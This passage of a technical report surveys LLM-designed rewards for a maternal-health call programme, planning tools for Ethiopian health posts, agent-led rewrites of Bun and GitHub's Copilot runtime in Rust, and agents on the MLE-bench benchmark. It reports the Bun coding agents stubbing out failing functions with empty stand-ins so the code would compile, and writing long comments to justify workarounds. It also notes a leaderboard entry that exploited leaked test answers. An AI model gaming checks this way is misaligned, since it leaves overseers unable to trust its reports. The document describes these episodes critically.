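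Suppose, with invented numbers, that function X would raise listening by 12 per cent among older women and 1 per cent among women with low education, while function Y would raise it by 6 and 5 per cent. Adding the gains puts X ahead, by 13 to 11. Comparing only the smaller gains puts Y ahead, by 5 to 1, as does multiplying the gains, by 30 to 12. The user chooses between these rules in advance and can see why a function won.

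The same method can protect groups that the request does not mention. The user adds a further voter for each recorded characteristic, which prefers functions that leave the distribution of benefits across that characteristic as it was. Verma and colleagues compared this with simply telling the LLM to avoid side effects:

| Who chooses the function, and on what request | Gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift (lower is better) |
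|---|---|---|
| LLM, favour the named groups | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| LLM, favour them and leave others as they were | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Fixed rule, favour the named groups | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Fixed rule, favour them and leave others as they were | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The extra instruction to the LLM hardly reduced the side effects and eliminated the benefit. The fixed rule cut the side effects by about two-thirds, and the favoured groups still gained. The simulation covered 2,100 mothers, with a total of 210 calls a week. ARMMAN had few records of what happens after a call, so Verma and colleagues generated the effects of calls artificially. The figures therefore do not predict what would happen in the real programme.

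The protection also covers only what the database records. Behari and colleagues note that ARMMAN does not record caste or religion. This guards the women's privacy, but it means that neither the LLM nor the fixed rule could detect whether a new reward moved calls away from a caste or a religious minority.

### A bonus on top of the existing reward

A reward function that an LLM writes from scratch may neglect the programme's original aim of getting as many women as possible to listen. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) therefore keeps the original reward and lets the LLM add only a bonus. The bonus is a small number for each characteristic, such as +0.02 for older women and −0.01 for younger ones. The existing solver computes a plan from the combined reward. A program then compares the plan with the previous one, describes in words what changed, and adds this description to the LLM's instructions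 for the next round.

Under the instructions, the bonus applies only when a health worker calls the woman, so it rewards the call itself. The functions in Behari and colleagues' experiments reward listening instead. In a restless bandit, a bonus for calling raises a woman's Whittle index by exactly the amount of the bonus. In the example above, a bonus of 0.20 would raise the index of the mother with low education from 0.15 to 0.35, ahead of the other mother's 0.30. It would also raise the index of a woman whom a call would not help at all from zero to 0.20, whereas counting her listening four times as much would leave it at zero.

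Xiong and Tambe tested the method on 800 simulated mothers with 400 calls a week. Women with low incomes received 22 per cent of the calls under the original reward and 75 per cent after a request to prefer them "slightly". Total listening fell, as it did for every preference the researchers tried. Over five rounds, listening stayed fairly steady, while the system of Behari and colleagues produced large swings in both listening and the share of calls.

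The jump from 22 to 75 per cent again raises the question of what "slightly" means. The researchers' instructions to the LLM defined it as a target of 50 per cent, which the result exceeded. The log of another run, with a preference for older women, shows a small fault in the automatic feedback. After their share rose from 47.6 to 53.3 per cent, the program reported that the plan had met the 50 per cent target, but then recommended a larger bonus to reach it. The LLM did not change its numbers, so the fault did no harm.

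Xiong and Tambe also prove that the procedure settles on a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning no other plan does better on one of the two aims without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the solver always finds the best plan, which is infeasible for restless bandits of this size. It also assumes that the written feedback points toward improvement on average, which mathematics alone cannot establish because it depends on how an LLM behaves. Even where the proof applies, it does not determine which Pareto-optimal plan to choose. A plan that sends a tenth of the calls to women with low incomes and one that sends them nine-tenths could both be Pareto-optimal.

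### Where to build health posts in Ethiopia

The same group has worked with Ethiopia's Ministry of Health and Public Health Institute on decisions about building health posts, which are much harder to reverse than a phone call. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ministry plans more than 2,000 posts that can handle births, postnatal care and chronic illness. Each costs $300,000 to $400,000 before staff and equipment. So far 260 are in operation and 183 are under construction, and future annual budgets are uncertain.

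Their planning tool, HARP (Health Access Resource Planner), contains no LLM. It divides a region into one-kilometre squares and counts how many people could walk to a post within two hours. The basic method is greedy, placing each new post where it adds the most people to those already covered. For problems of this type, the resulting plan always reaches at least 63 per cent as many people as the best possible plan. Regions can also set quotas for their districts, for instance in proportion to the share of births at home without help.

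HARP can use a plan that officials have already made. It keeps none of their sites, then one, then two, up to all of them, and each time fills the remaining places greedily. The best of the resulting plans covers at least as many people as the officials' plan and the purely greedy one, because both are among the candidates. It can also cover more people than either. In a small worked example with three posts, the greedy plan covers 62 people, the officials' plan covers 60, and a plan that keeps one of the officials' sites covers 67.

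Choo and colleagues applied this to posts planners had already built in three regions. The greedy plans would have covered more people than the planners' choices, and in 25 districts a mixture of the two did better than either. In one district, the mixture would have covered about 20 per cent more people than the planners' sites and 2 per cent more than the greedy ones. The comparison counts only people within walking distance, and planners may have had other reasons for their choices, such as difficult terrain or local politics.

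A second system, LEG (Large language model and Extended Greedy), takes in reasons of this kind. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an LLM reads advice in ordinary language and decides how many posts each district should get, after which the greedy method finds the sites within the districts. Two settings limit the LLM's influence: α is the share of the posts for which the program may overrule it, and β is how close its choice must come to the best available one to be accepted. If there are 20 posts to place, α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, then for about the first ten posts the program follows the LLM's choice of district only if the best site there would add at least 80 per cent as many people as the best site anywhere. For the rest it always follows the LLM.

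Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan reaches at least this share of the people that the best possible plan would cover:

1 − e^(−αβ)

With both settings at 1, this guarantees 63 per cent, the same as the greedy method. In the example it guarantees 33 per cent, and if α is 0 it guarantees nothing. The main experiments, which compared giving the LLM feedback in words with giving it feedback in numbers, used α = 0. Trabelsi and colleagues report that the plans always met the guarantee, but any plan would meet it at that setting.

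Plans followed the advice more closely when the feedback was in words, and covered slightly more people when it was in numbers. The advice came from Google's Gemini rather than from Ethiopian planners. Trabelsi and colleagues had Gemini write 20 sentences on behalf of four imaginary experts, with deliberate contradictions, and Gemini also wrote the formula that scored how well each plan followed them. The experiment therefore tests whether one LLM can follow another's advice. In all three regions, coverage fell as agreement with the advice rose. Trabelsi and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that human experts bring extra knowledge, such as which districts have the poorest health. The experiment cannot show whether that knowledge is worth the loss, because no human expert gave advice.

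### Choosing among plans

By the end of 2025, Tambe's group was describing a smaller job for LLMs. Kong and colleagues start with how hard it is to fit a mathematical plan to what an organization knows and needs from week to week. Their oldest example is ARMOR, a program that has scheduled security patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. Other agencies adopted the approach, but people had to rework the schedules by hand whenever an event such as the Olympics changed the agencies' priorities.

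In the process Kong and colleagues propose, a manager explains in writing or speech what has changed. An LLM turns this into a new term in the reward or a fixed limit, such as no visits to a certain village this week. An existing solver computes the plan, and the LLM runs simulations and adjusts the formula until the result meets the request. The manager then chooses from a few plans based on different interpretations of what they said.

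The last step addresses the problem that the word "slightly" posed in the earlier experiments. A manager at ARMMAN could compare plans in which a favoured woman counts 1.2, four or 21 times as much as others, and see how many calls each group would get and how much listening the programme would lose under each plan. People often find it easier to choose between results than to specify a weight. However, the manager can still choose only from the interpretations the LLM offers.

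In the 2024 proposal, the LLM had to work out what the problem was. Now it receives a finished mathematical model and a solver, and translates changes in priorities into a form they can use. It also has a much smaller role in simulating people. Where data are missing, Kong and colleagues want to use diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, which learn to produce new examples that resemble real ones. In their work on HIV prevention, such a model could generate realistic contact networks when researchers know only part of the real one.

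None of the systems described here covers all three phases of the 2024 proposal. Behari and colleagues, Xiong and Tambe, and Trabelsi and colleagues all began after people had decided what to model and what data to use, and all stopped at simulation. Kong and colleagues, however, refer to "deployments" of the Ethiopian tools in Afar and Somali, two of the regions in the experiments. Choo and colleagues, who built HARP, call their results a proof of concept, not official policy recommendations.

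## Coding agents that rewrite large programs

The word "slightly" caused trouble in the ARMMAN experiments because nobody had specified what the manager wanted in a form a computer could check. Engineers who move a program from one programming language to another already have most of such a specification, because the new program should behave like the old one, which still runs and usually comes with tests. In 2026 two engineers used coding agents for such rewrites, each of more than half a million lines. Neither project trained a predictor, although one of the programs is the scaffold of a coding agent.

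### How agents rewrote Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects some of them and in other cases automatically adds the code that releases memory.

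Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a rewrite had seemed out of the question because it would have taken a small team a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features. Sumner then tried it with an unreleased model from Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude and had bought Bun in December 2025. The account is therefore an Anthropic employee's description of the company's own product, though readers can check much of it in Bun's public code.

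The agents could check their code in three ways. They could read the Zig version to see what each part should do. The Rust compiler listed each error with its file and line. Bun's tests compared the program's behaviour with the expected results. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests make almost 1.4 million separate checks.

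The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner discussed with Claude for about three hours how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. Agents also went through the data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory has to last.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
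4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A program grouped them by component and gave each group to a set of agents.
5. Agents got Bun's basic commands to run, one after another.
6. They worked through the failing tests, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

In the translation and repair stages, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. All of them were Claude, but the reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code closed a connection and immediately released its memory, which another part of the program would use a moment later. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing agent found the fault before the code was added to the program.

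Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. The agents would also stay close to the Zig original instead of improving the design, so that the team could still find its way around the code. After that, Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output. When a fault kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

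Some of these faults arose because agents interfered with each other. Two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in a folder it shared with others, and another undid it. Sumner banned such commands. A later fault was closer to the difficulties with reward functions. Asked to get every component to compile, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. These compiled, so the agents had satisfied the instruction. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before accepting the finished code, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

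### What broke afterwards

The complete test suite passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new code into the project's main version. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Programmers often add a line that checks an assumption while the program runs. In Zig, Bun's version of this check always ran the code inside it. Rust removes the similar check, along with any code inside it, from the version users receive. One such line also registered a file for live reloading, which lets web developers see their changes immediately. Live reloading then failed in some projects, although it worked in the Bun developers' test builds.

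Another regression came from a placeholder value that an agent had put in. It lowered the number of long file names the program could track from about 8.4 million in the Zig version to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release, by Sumner's count. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this independently by searching an installed copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

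Eight weeks after the merge, Bun's Rust version was still available to the public only as a preview. By then the team had gone through 11 rounds of AI security review and had started feeding random input to the parts of Bun that read files. These tests had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 corrections, which people reviewed.

### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, took the other route when it moved its Copilot runtime, the scaffold behind a family of coding agents, to Rust. GitHub wanted to build the runtime directly into programs written in six languages, which was difficult while it depended on the software that runs TypeScript. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarizes how Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the move.

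| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's time | Most of the 11 days | About three weeks |
| Lead engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

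Coding agents moved GitHub's Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust. They replaced one component at a time in the version already in use, and the new Rust parts ran alongside the remaining TypeScript. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took 128 separate changes, with automated tests and human review. GitHub published 135 releases during the migration, so users were running the new code well before the last component was finished.

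GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) writes that this is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. Sumner read much of the Bun code alongside the original, but because there was so much of it, the decision to accept it also depended on the tests and on evidence that the reviewing agents were catching real faults.

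### When the tests are incomplete

Both projects could rely on tests because people had spent years writing them. Other programs have users who depend on behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic faced this problem when it rewrote in Rust the Python service that connects customers' programs to Claude. The company's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, and that it was harder to establish that this version behaved like the old one. Anthropic used the running Python service as the standard, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Comparing a new program with the old one can thus reveal differences that tests miss, but only on the inputs that someone thinks to compare.

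*From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes using an LLM to translate OpenAI's Codex agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, with revisions guided by public benchmarks for coding agents. Python needs fewer lines for the same job, which may explain part of the difference. But a benchmark covers only the features its tasks use, so a rising score would not reveal that a rarely used feature was missing.

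### Measuring the gain in speed

The time savings in the table are estimates by the engineers who led the work. Nobody did either rewrite by hand for comparison, and probably nobody would have. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was impractical before agents.

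Such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20 per cent.

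METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial needed about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks on which it helped most were missing from the comparison. METR also had difficulty timing developers who ran several agents at once.

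These trials are out of date as a measure of the tools, since Sumner used a much stronger model. They are still a good reason to distrust a developer's impression of having saved a fifth of the time. An error of that size would hardly matter for Bun, where the rewrite took 11 days and Sumner estimated three years of work by hand. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, the manual work would have taken one engineer more than three months. The trials also tested a different kind of work, ordinary fixes and additions, for which the developers knew much of what counts as a good solution but had not written it down. In the first trial, they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

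### Passing the tests and being mergeable

The people who maintain a project may refuse to merge a change even if it passes every test. Suppose a clinic's program for listing reminder calls crashes whenever a patient has no phone number, and a test checks whether the program now produces a list. An agent could make it skip every record that causes an error. The test would pass, but the program would also silently leave out patients whose records have other faults, such as a date in the wrong format. A second agent might handle missing numbers correctly but write a new function for reading phone numbers when the project already has one, and rearrange several unrelated files. The clinic would get the right list, but its programmers would have to keep two functions consistent and review more changes.

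Tests check the behaviour their writers thought of. Maintainers also consider untested cases and the work a change will cause later. *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that the company Cognition built around maintainers' judgement. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means in each. The criteria include whether the change is correct, comes with good tests, stays within the scope of the task and follows the project's style.

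The agent receives a copy of the project and one issue to resolve, and works without help. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines tests the agent has not seen with a maintainer's list of requirements. Cognition reports that this grading wrongly accepts a solution 81 per cent less often than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark in October 2026. The following month, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Cognition designed the benchmark to be hard, and by this measure the best agents still fall short on about half of it. This is compatible with the success of the Bun rewrite, because Sumner had settled the questions of design and style in advance by telling the agents to copy the original.

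Writing down a maintainer's judgement takes a long time. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, although they knew the project thoroughly and each task concerned a single issue.

### A new system has no original to copy

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as a specification, and that new software is harder because people often find out what it should do by trial and error. The hospital in Zurich had no earlier predictor from which to take a definition of a missed appointment, so nobody could have written a test for one until the team chose the two-day rule. ARMMAN likewise had to decide what to count as engagement before anyone could write a program to increase it.

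A faithful copy also preserves the original's mistakes. The agents that rewrote Bun copied an error from the Zig code that made the program look one place too far in a list, and real projects then ran into it because of the lower limit on file names. If agents had translated SAHELI's first version into another language, they would have had to keep its three-week wait between calls to pass the tests, though ARMMAN later lengthened that wait.

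## Agents in machine-learning competitions

Entrants in a machine-learning competition have no program to copy, but the organisers choose the question, supply the data and set the formula that ranks the entries. One task on Kaggle, the best-known competition website, was to identify which comments from the forum Reddit broke a given rule. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes how an agent working on this task held out one rule at a time when it checked its model, because the test included rules that did not appear in the training data.

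Machine-learning competitions have become the usual test for agents that build predictors, because a program can grade the results and many people have already tried the same problems.

### How MLE-bench awards medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle competitions. For each one, the agent receives the task description, the data, the measure of success and the required format, and must submit predictions for a test set whose answers it cannot see. Because Kaggle does not release the answers to its own tests, Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the original training data.

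The usual limit is 24 hours per task. The benchmark's public page, *MLE-Bench*, also recommends at least three runs and a modest graphics processor (GPU), the A10. Teams may use other hardware if they report it.

A grading program compares the agent's score with the original human leaderboard. Under Kaggle's rules, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 40 per cent in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10 per cent in those with 1,000 or more. The main measure, the medal rate, is the percentage of tasks on which the agent earns any medal.

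### Medal rates since 2024

The best performer in 2024 was OpenAI's model o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, which earned medals on 16.9 per cent of the tasks. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.4 per cent for ML-Master 2.0, and *AIBuildAI* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported 63.1 per cent for the system of the same name. *ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei, reached 70.2 per cent. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0 per cent, the highest score that does not rely on leaked answers, with twice the usual time.

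| System | Language model | Time and GPUs per task | Medal rate, all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, 2024 | o1-preview | 24 hours, one A10 | 16.9% |
| ML-Master 2.0, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours, two RTX 4090 | 56.4% |
| AIBuildAI, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours, one A100 | 63.1% |
| ScienceFlow, August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | 70.2% |
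| AIBuildAI-2, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, November 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, November 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours, one A100 | 76.0% |

The official leaderboard also lists 77.8 per cent for a system called Disarray, from February 2026. Its entry has the mark that the maintainers use when a team reports that its agent exploited leaked test answers.

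The three systems at about 70 per cent are effectively tied. A rate of 70.7 per cent is 53 medals, and ScienceFlow's three runs earned 54, 53 and 51. Pro² Agent ran only once with each time limit, and earned four more medals with a second day. Hardware also affects the scores. The Huawei team estimates from its records that ScienceFlow would have scored 63.6 per cent with one GPU per task, about the same as AIBuildAI.

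Many teams run only the 22 easiest tasks (MLE-bench Lite) because the full benchmark is expensive. Lite scores are higher and should be listed separately. AIBuildAI earned medals on 77.3 per cent of the Lite tasks but only 46.7 per cent of the 15 hardest. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.7 per cent on a selected subset. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a Lite campaign in which the grades were visible between rounds and influenced later work, so the hidden test had become development data.

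Medals are also a coarse measure of performance. On a task about eye disease, one agent's score stayed at 0.9194 for hours, just below the 0.9196 needed for silver. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that agents won no gold medals on 12 of 17 tasks and won 17 of their 31 golds on a single task with a small leaderboard. One method's gold-medal rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but it beat a smaller share of the human entries on average.

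### AIDE's tree of programs

In AIDE, the LLM writes complete programs and the scaffold runs them. Each program trains a model and scores it on development data that the program has set aside for validation. The scaffold stores the programs in a tree, where each revision is a child of the program it revises. As Chen, Peng and colleagues summarize, the scaffold can prompt the LLM to draft a new program, debug one that failed or improve one that works.

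One of the Lite tasks is to tell which of three horror writers wrote a sentence. A search might begin like this, with invented scores for which lower is better:

| Program | Origin | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Draft that counts words | 0.48 |
| B | Draft that adapts an existing language model | Crashes |
| C | Repair of B | 0.36 |
| D | Revision of C with longer training | 0.39 |
| E | Revision of C that averages three trained copies | 0.33 |

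D turned out worse than C, so the scaffold went back to C for the next revision. It will now prompt for a revision of E, because the search is greedy and always starts from the best program so far. A bad idea therefore wastes only the time it took to test. But the search may never return to A, even if a better way of counting words would have made it the best program. Later systems often use rules that give some preference to branches with few attempts.

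In AIDE, the LLM writes each program in full, then the scaffold runs it and sends back the result. The LLM cannot open the data files or test individual lines while writing, so problems show up only in that result.

### AIBuildAI's manager, designer, coder and tuner

AIBuildAI divides the work among several agents, each of which can make many LLM calls and use tools before it reports back. Zhang and colleagues describe a run on a task that asks for the outlines of aircraft condensation trails in satellite images:

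1. A setup agent installs the software.
2. The designer proposes seven plans, based on different kinds of neural network for marking regions in an image.
3. The manager selects four of them.
4. The coder turns each plan into a program, runs it and corrects the errors until it works.
5. The tuner trains the models, reads the logs and adjusts settings such as the speed of learning.
6. The manager looks at the results and sends two plans back to the designer. One gets a different formula for penalizing errors during training, and the other a new schedule for the speed of learning. The coder and the tuner then repeat their steps.
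7. An aggregator combines the two strongest models. For every pixel it adds 30 per cent of one model's probability to 70 per cent of the other's, and marks a trail if the result exceeds 0.8.

The final program scored 0.660 on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect.

AIDE follows a fixed rule for choosing which program to revise, whereas AIBuildAI's manager decides after reading the history of all the candidates. The manager can therefore stop work on a plan that has a fair score but no obvious way to improve. It is hard to tell whether this division of labour produced the medals. Zhang and colleagues show AIBuildAI ahead of two rivals on each of 30 image and language tasks. But over all 75 tasks, it leads one of them, MLEvolve, by less than two points, and MLEvolve used a different LLM and half as much time.

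### Lessons from earlier tasks

Most of these agents start every competition from nothing, whereas a person would draw on experience from earlier ones. ML-Master 2.0 keeps notes at three levels. During a task, it holds the raw record of its current plan, including code, error messages and scores. When it finishes the plan, it replaces the record with a short summary, such as a warning that a certain column hurts performance. At the end of the task, it condenses the run into general advice and files this under a description of the task. For a new task, it looks up the descriptions closest in meaning and gives the LLM the advice stored with them. According to *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), this store of advice began with lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions.

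Zhu and colleagues credit this accumulation of notes for the rise from their earlier system's 29.3 per cent to 56.4 per cent. The new system also used a newer model and had 24 hours instead of 12, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes.

In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) ran a more direct test with HASTE, a system that sorts its lessons by how widely they apply. Five lessons are general, 46 each apply to one type of data (tables, text or images), and 108 each apply to a single competition. After each round, an LLM decides whether to move a new lesson to a more general level. One general lesson is that combining a strong model with a weaker one can make results worse. It came from a task on photographs of cats and dogs and later prevented the same mistake in two other image competitions.

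On Lite, with 12 hours per task and no lessons, HASTE earned medals on 9 of the 22 tasks. Kim and colleagues then repeated the 13 failed tasks with the general and data-type lessons loaded, and HASTE earned medals on 8 of them, bringing the total to 17 of 22 (77.3 per cent). Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt, since they did not repeat the nine successes and the total therefore could not fall.

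Their test on eight competitions avoids this problem. With all 159 lessons available and sorted by level, HASTE earned eight medals. It earned five when the LLM received all the lessons at once and five when it received none. Loading all the lessons at once also doubled the amount of text the LLM produced. The test covered only eight tasks with one run each, but the result suggests that stored lessons help only if the agent gets the relevant ones.

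### Training a smaller model for the work

The systems above put new scaffolds around existing models, but Du, Shi and colleagues changed the model itself in *MLExpert* (October 2026). They started with Qwen3.6, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) at a time, and trained it in three stages.

| Stage of training | Medal rate on Lite |
|---|---|
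| Before training | 37.9% |
| Imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| Imitating larger models on competition and scientific tasks | 62.1% |
| Learning from its own experiments | 72.7% |

For the second stage, Du and colleagues kept 636 runs by larger models. If a run reached a good result and then got much worse, they cut it off near its best point so that MLExpert would not learn to repeat the decline.

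In the last stage, the model tried tasks itself and received a reward after each experiment. A crash it caused scored −1, a valid entry without a medal −0.4, bronze or silver 1, and gold 2, with a small bonus or penalty for doing better or worse than the previous entry. Each reward applied to every decision since the previous experiment. Two methods that rewarded whole runs rather than single experiments left the model at 56.1 and 60.6 per cent, lower than before this stage.

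MLExpert matched two much larger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in the same scaffold. It kept most of its gain when run in Claude Code, where it reached 69.7 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for the untrained model. A small open model can run on an organization's own computers, which could matter to a hospital that isn't allowed to send its records elsewhere.

The medals were both the training reward and the test measure, though Du and colleagues removed all MLE-bench competitions from the training tasks. They also tested the model on ten problems from NatureBench, in which agents try to beat the published results of scientific papers. The model succeeded on none before training and five afterward, while Kimi K3 succeeded on seven. This is some evidence of wider skill, but the training had included scientific tasks made in a similar way from other papers.

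### A plain coding agent does as well

Most published scores come from systems that differ in scaffold, model and hardware. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, held model and hardware constant and varied the scaffold. On 30 tasks from MLE-bench, every system had the same model, 24 hours and one A100 GPU. They compared four elaborate systems, including ScienceFlow and MLEvolve, with Malena, a single session of a coding agent. Malena can run code, check the remaining time and register its answers. If it stops early, a short message prompts it to continue.

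Using the model GLM 5.2, Malena earned medals on 62.5 per cent of the tasks, while the best elaborate system earned them on 47.1 per cent. No elaborate system did significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve scored slightly higher than Malena, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Brilliantov and colleagues also added the usual components one at a time. By far the largest gain came from letting the LLM open files and run code, which AIDE does not allow. With this ability, the agent won medals at the same rate whether it used a greedy search or one that also favours little-explored branches. Running three agents in parallel and letting them exchange messages lowered the medal rate on 14 harder tasks from 55.7 to 33.3 per cent. The best solutions the three agents found would have earned medals on 53.0 per cent, but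 the agents did not always submit them.

MLExpert's rivals scored about the same on Lite in different scaffolds. Compared with their results in the scaffold that Du and colleagues built, GLM-5.3 did better by one task in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 did worse by one in OpenAI's Codex. Kimi K3 did equally well in the two scaffolds it was tested in.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Pro² Agent. Before it writes a solution, it lists what might limit the score, looks for remedies in the literature and then tests one change at a time. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared it on Lite with a simple coding loop that used the same models. Pro² Agent's first complete program earned a medal on 57.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 12.1 per cent for the simple loop. After five tested programs, the rates were 66.7 and 30.3 per cent. Pro² Agent had a large head start, but it took 11 minutes to produce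 its first program and the simple loop took only 2, so a fair test would compare them after equal time. Both also use Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the code, and a light model like this may gain more from extra structure.

In the study of Malena, the LLM cost about $12 per task, and 24 hours on an A100 cost between $24 and $85, depending on the provider. One run through all 75 tasks would therefore cost roughly $2,700 to $7,300. The LLM cost only about $2 per task for one of the elaborate systems, because that system regularly started fresh sessions, while Malena sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 10 hours, so a user with one problem to solve could often stop before 24 hours.

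### Old competitions, new models

Past competitions have public forums and published winning solutions, many of them older than the models. *AgentGA* (2026) points out that an LLM's training data may have included the task descriptions, the discussions of leaks and even complete programs. An agent that has memorized a winning solution can earn a medal without developing its own.

Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 by measuring how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition and by rewriting the descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. Neither test showed a clear effect on its scores. But GPT-4o earned medals on fewer than a tenth of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about later models, which may remember more and can make better use of it. Brilliantov and colleagues found that Malena, with two different models, arrived at a trick popular on Kaggle: using a model's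 predictions for unlabelled examples as extra training data. They call this an independent rediscovery, but a model that had read about the trick on Kaggle would have done the same.

Memorized solutions matter less in a comparison of two scaffolds that use the same model, since both start with the same knowledge. The finding about plain coding agents therefore stands even if the models remember some solutions. Memorization is more of a concern for the rise from 16.9 to 76.0 per cent, because the models changed along with everything else.

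Newer tasks provide another check on whether memory explains the medals. On 40 tasks from NatureBench, with 8 hours for each, Malena beat the published result 21.7 per cent of the time with GLM 5.2 and 26.7 per cent with Kimi K3. These figures count the best of any number of graded attempts, which raises the rates. They are still lower than the medal rates, but that doesn't prove the medals came from memory, because beating a published result is usually harder than winning bronze. The models may also have been trained on some of the papers behind these tasks, which appeared between about 2022 and 2025.

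The human entrants also had only the tools of their time. In a 2013 competition on recognizing birds by their sound, MLExpert raised its AUC from 0.58 to 0.964, mainly by adapting a type of audio neural network that was introduced in 2021. A medal there reflects eight years of progress in the field as well as the agent's skill. But people usually had weeks or months and saw a provisional score after each entry, while the agent had 12 hours and no test score. The agent's newer tools and the rule that gives bronze to 40 per cent of the teams in a small competition both weaken the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a medal puts an agent on a par with top human practitioners. The difference in tools doesn't matter to a user who wants a good bird detector today.

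### Work the organisers had already done

Entrants in a competition on missed appointments would receive a finished table with a column of correct outcomes. The Zurich team had to define and build that column itself. Competition medals don't reward this work because the organisers do it beforehand.

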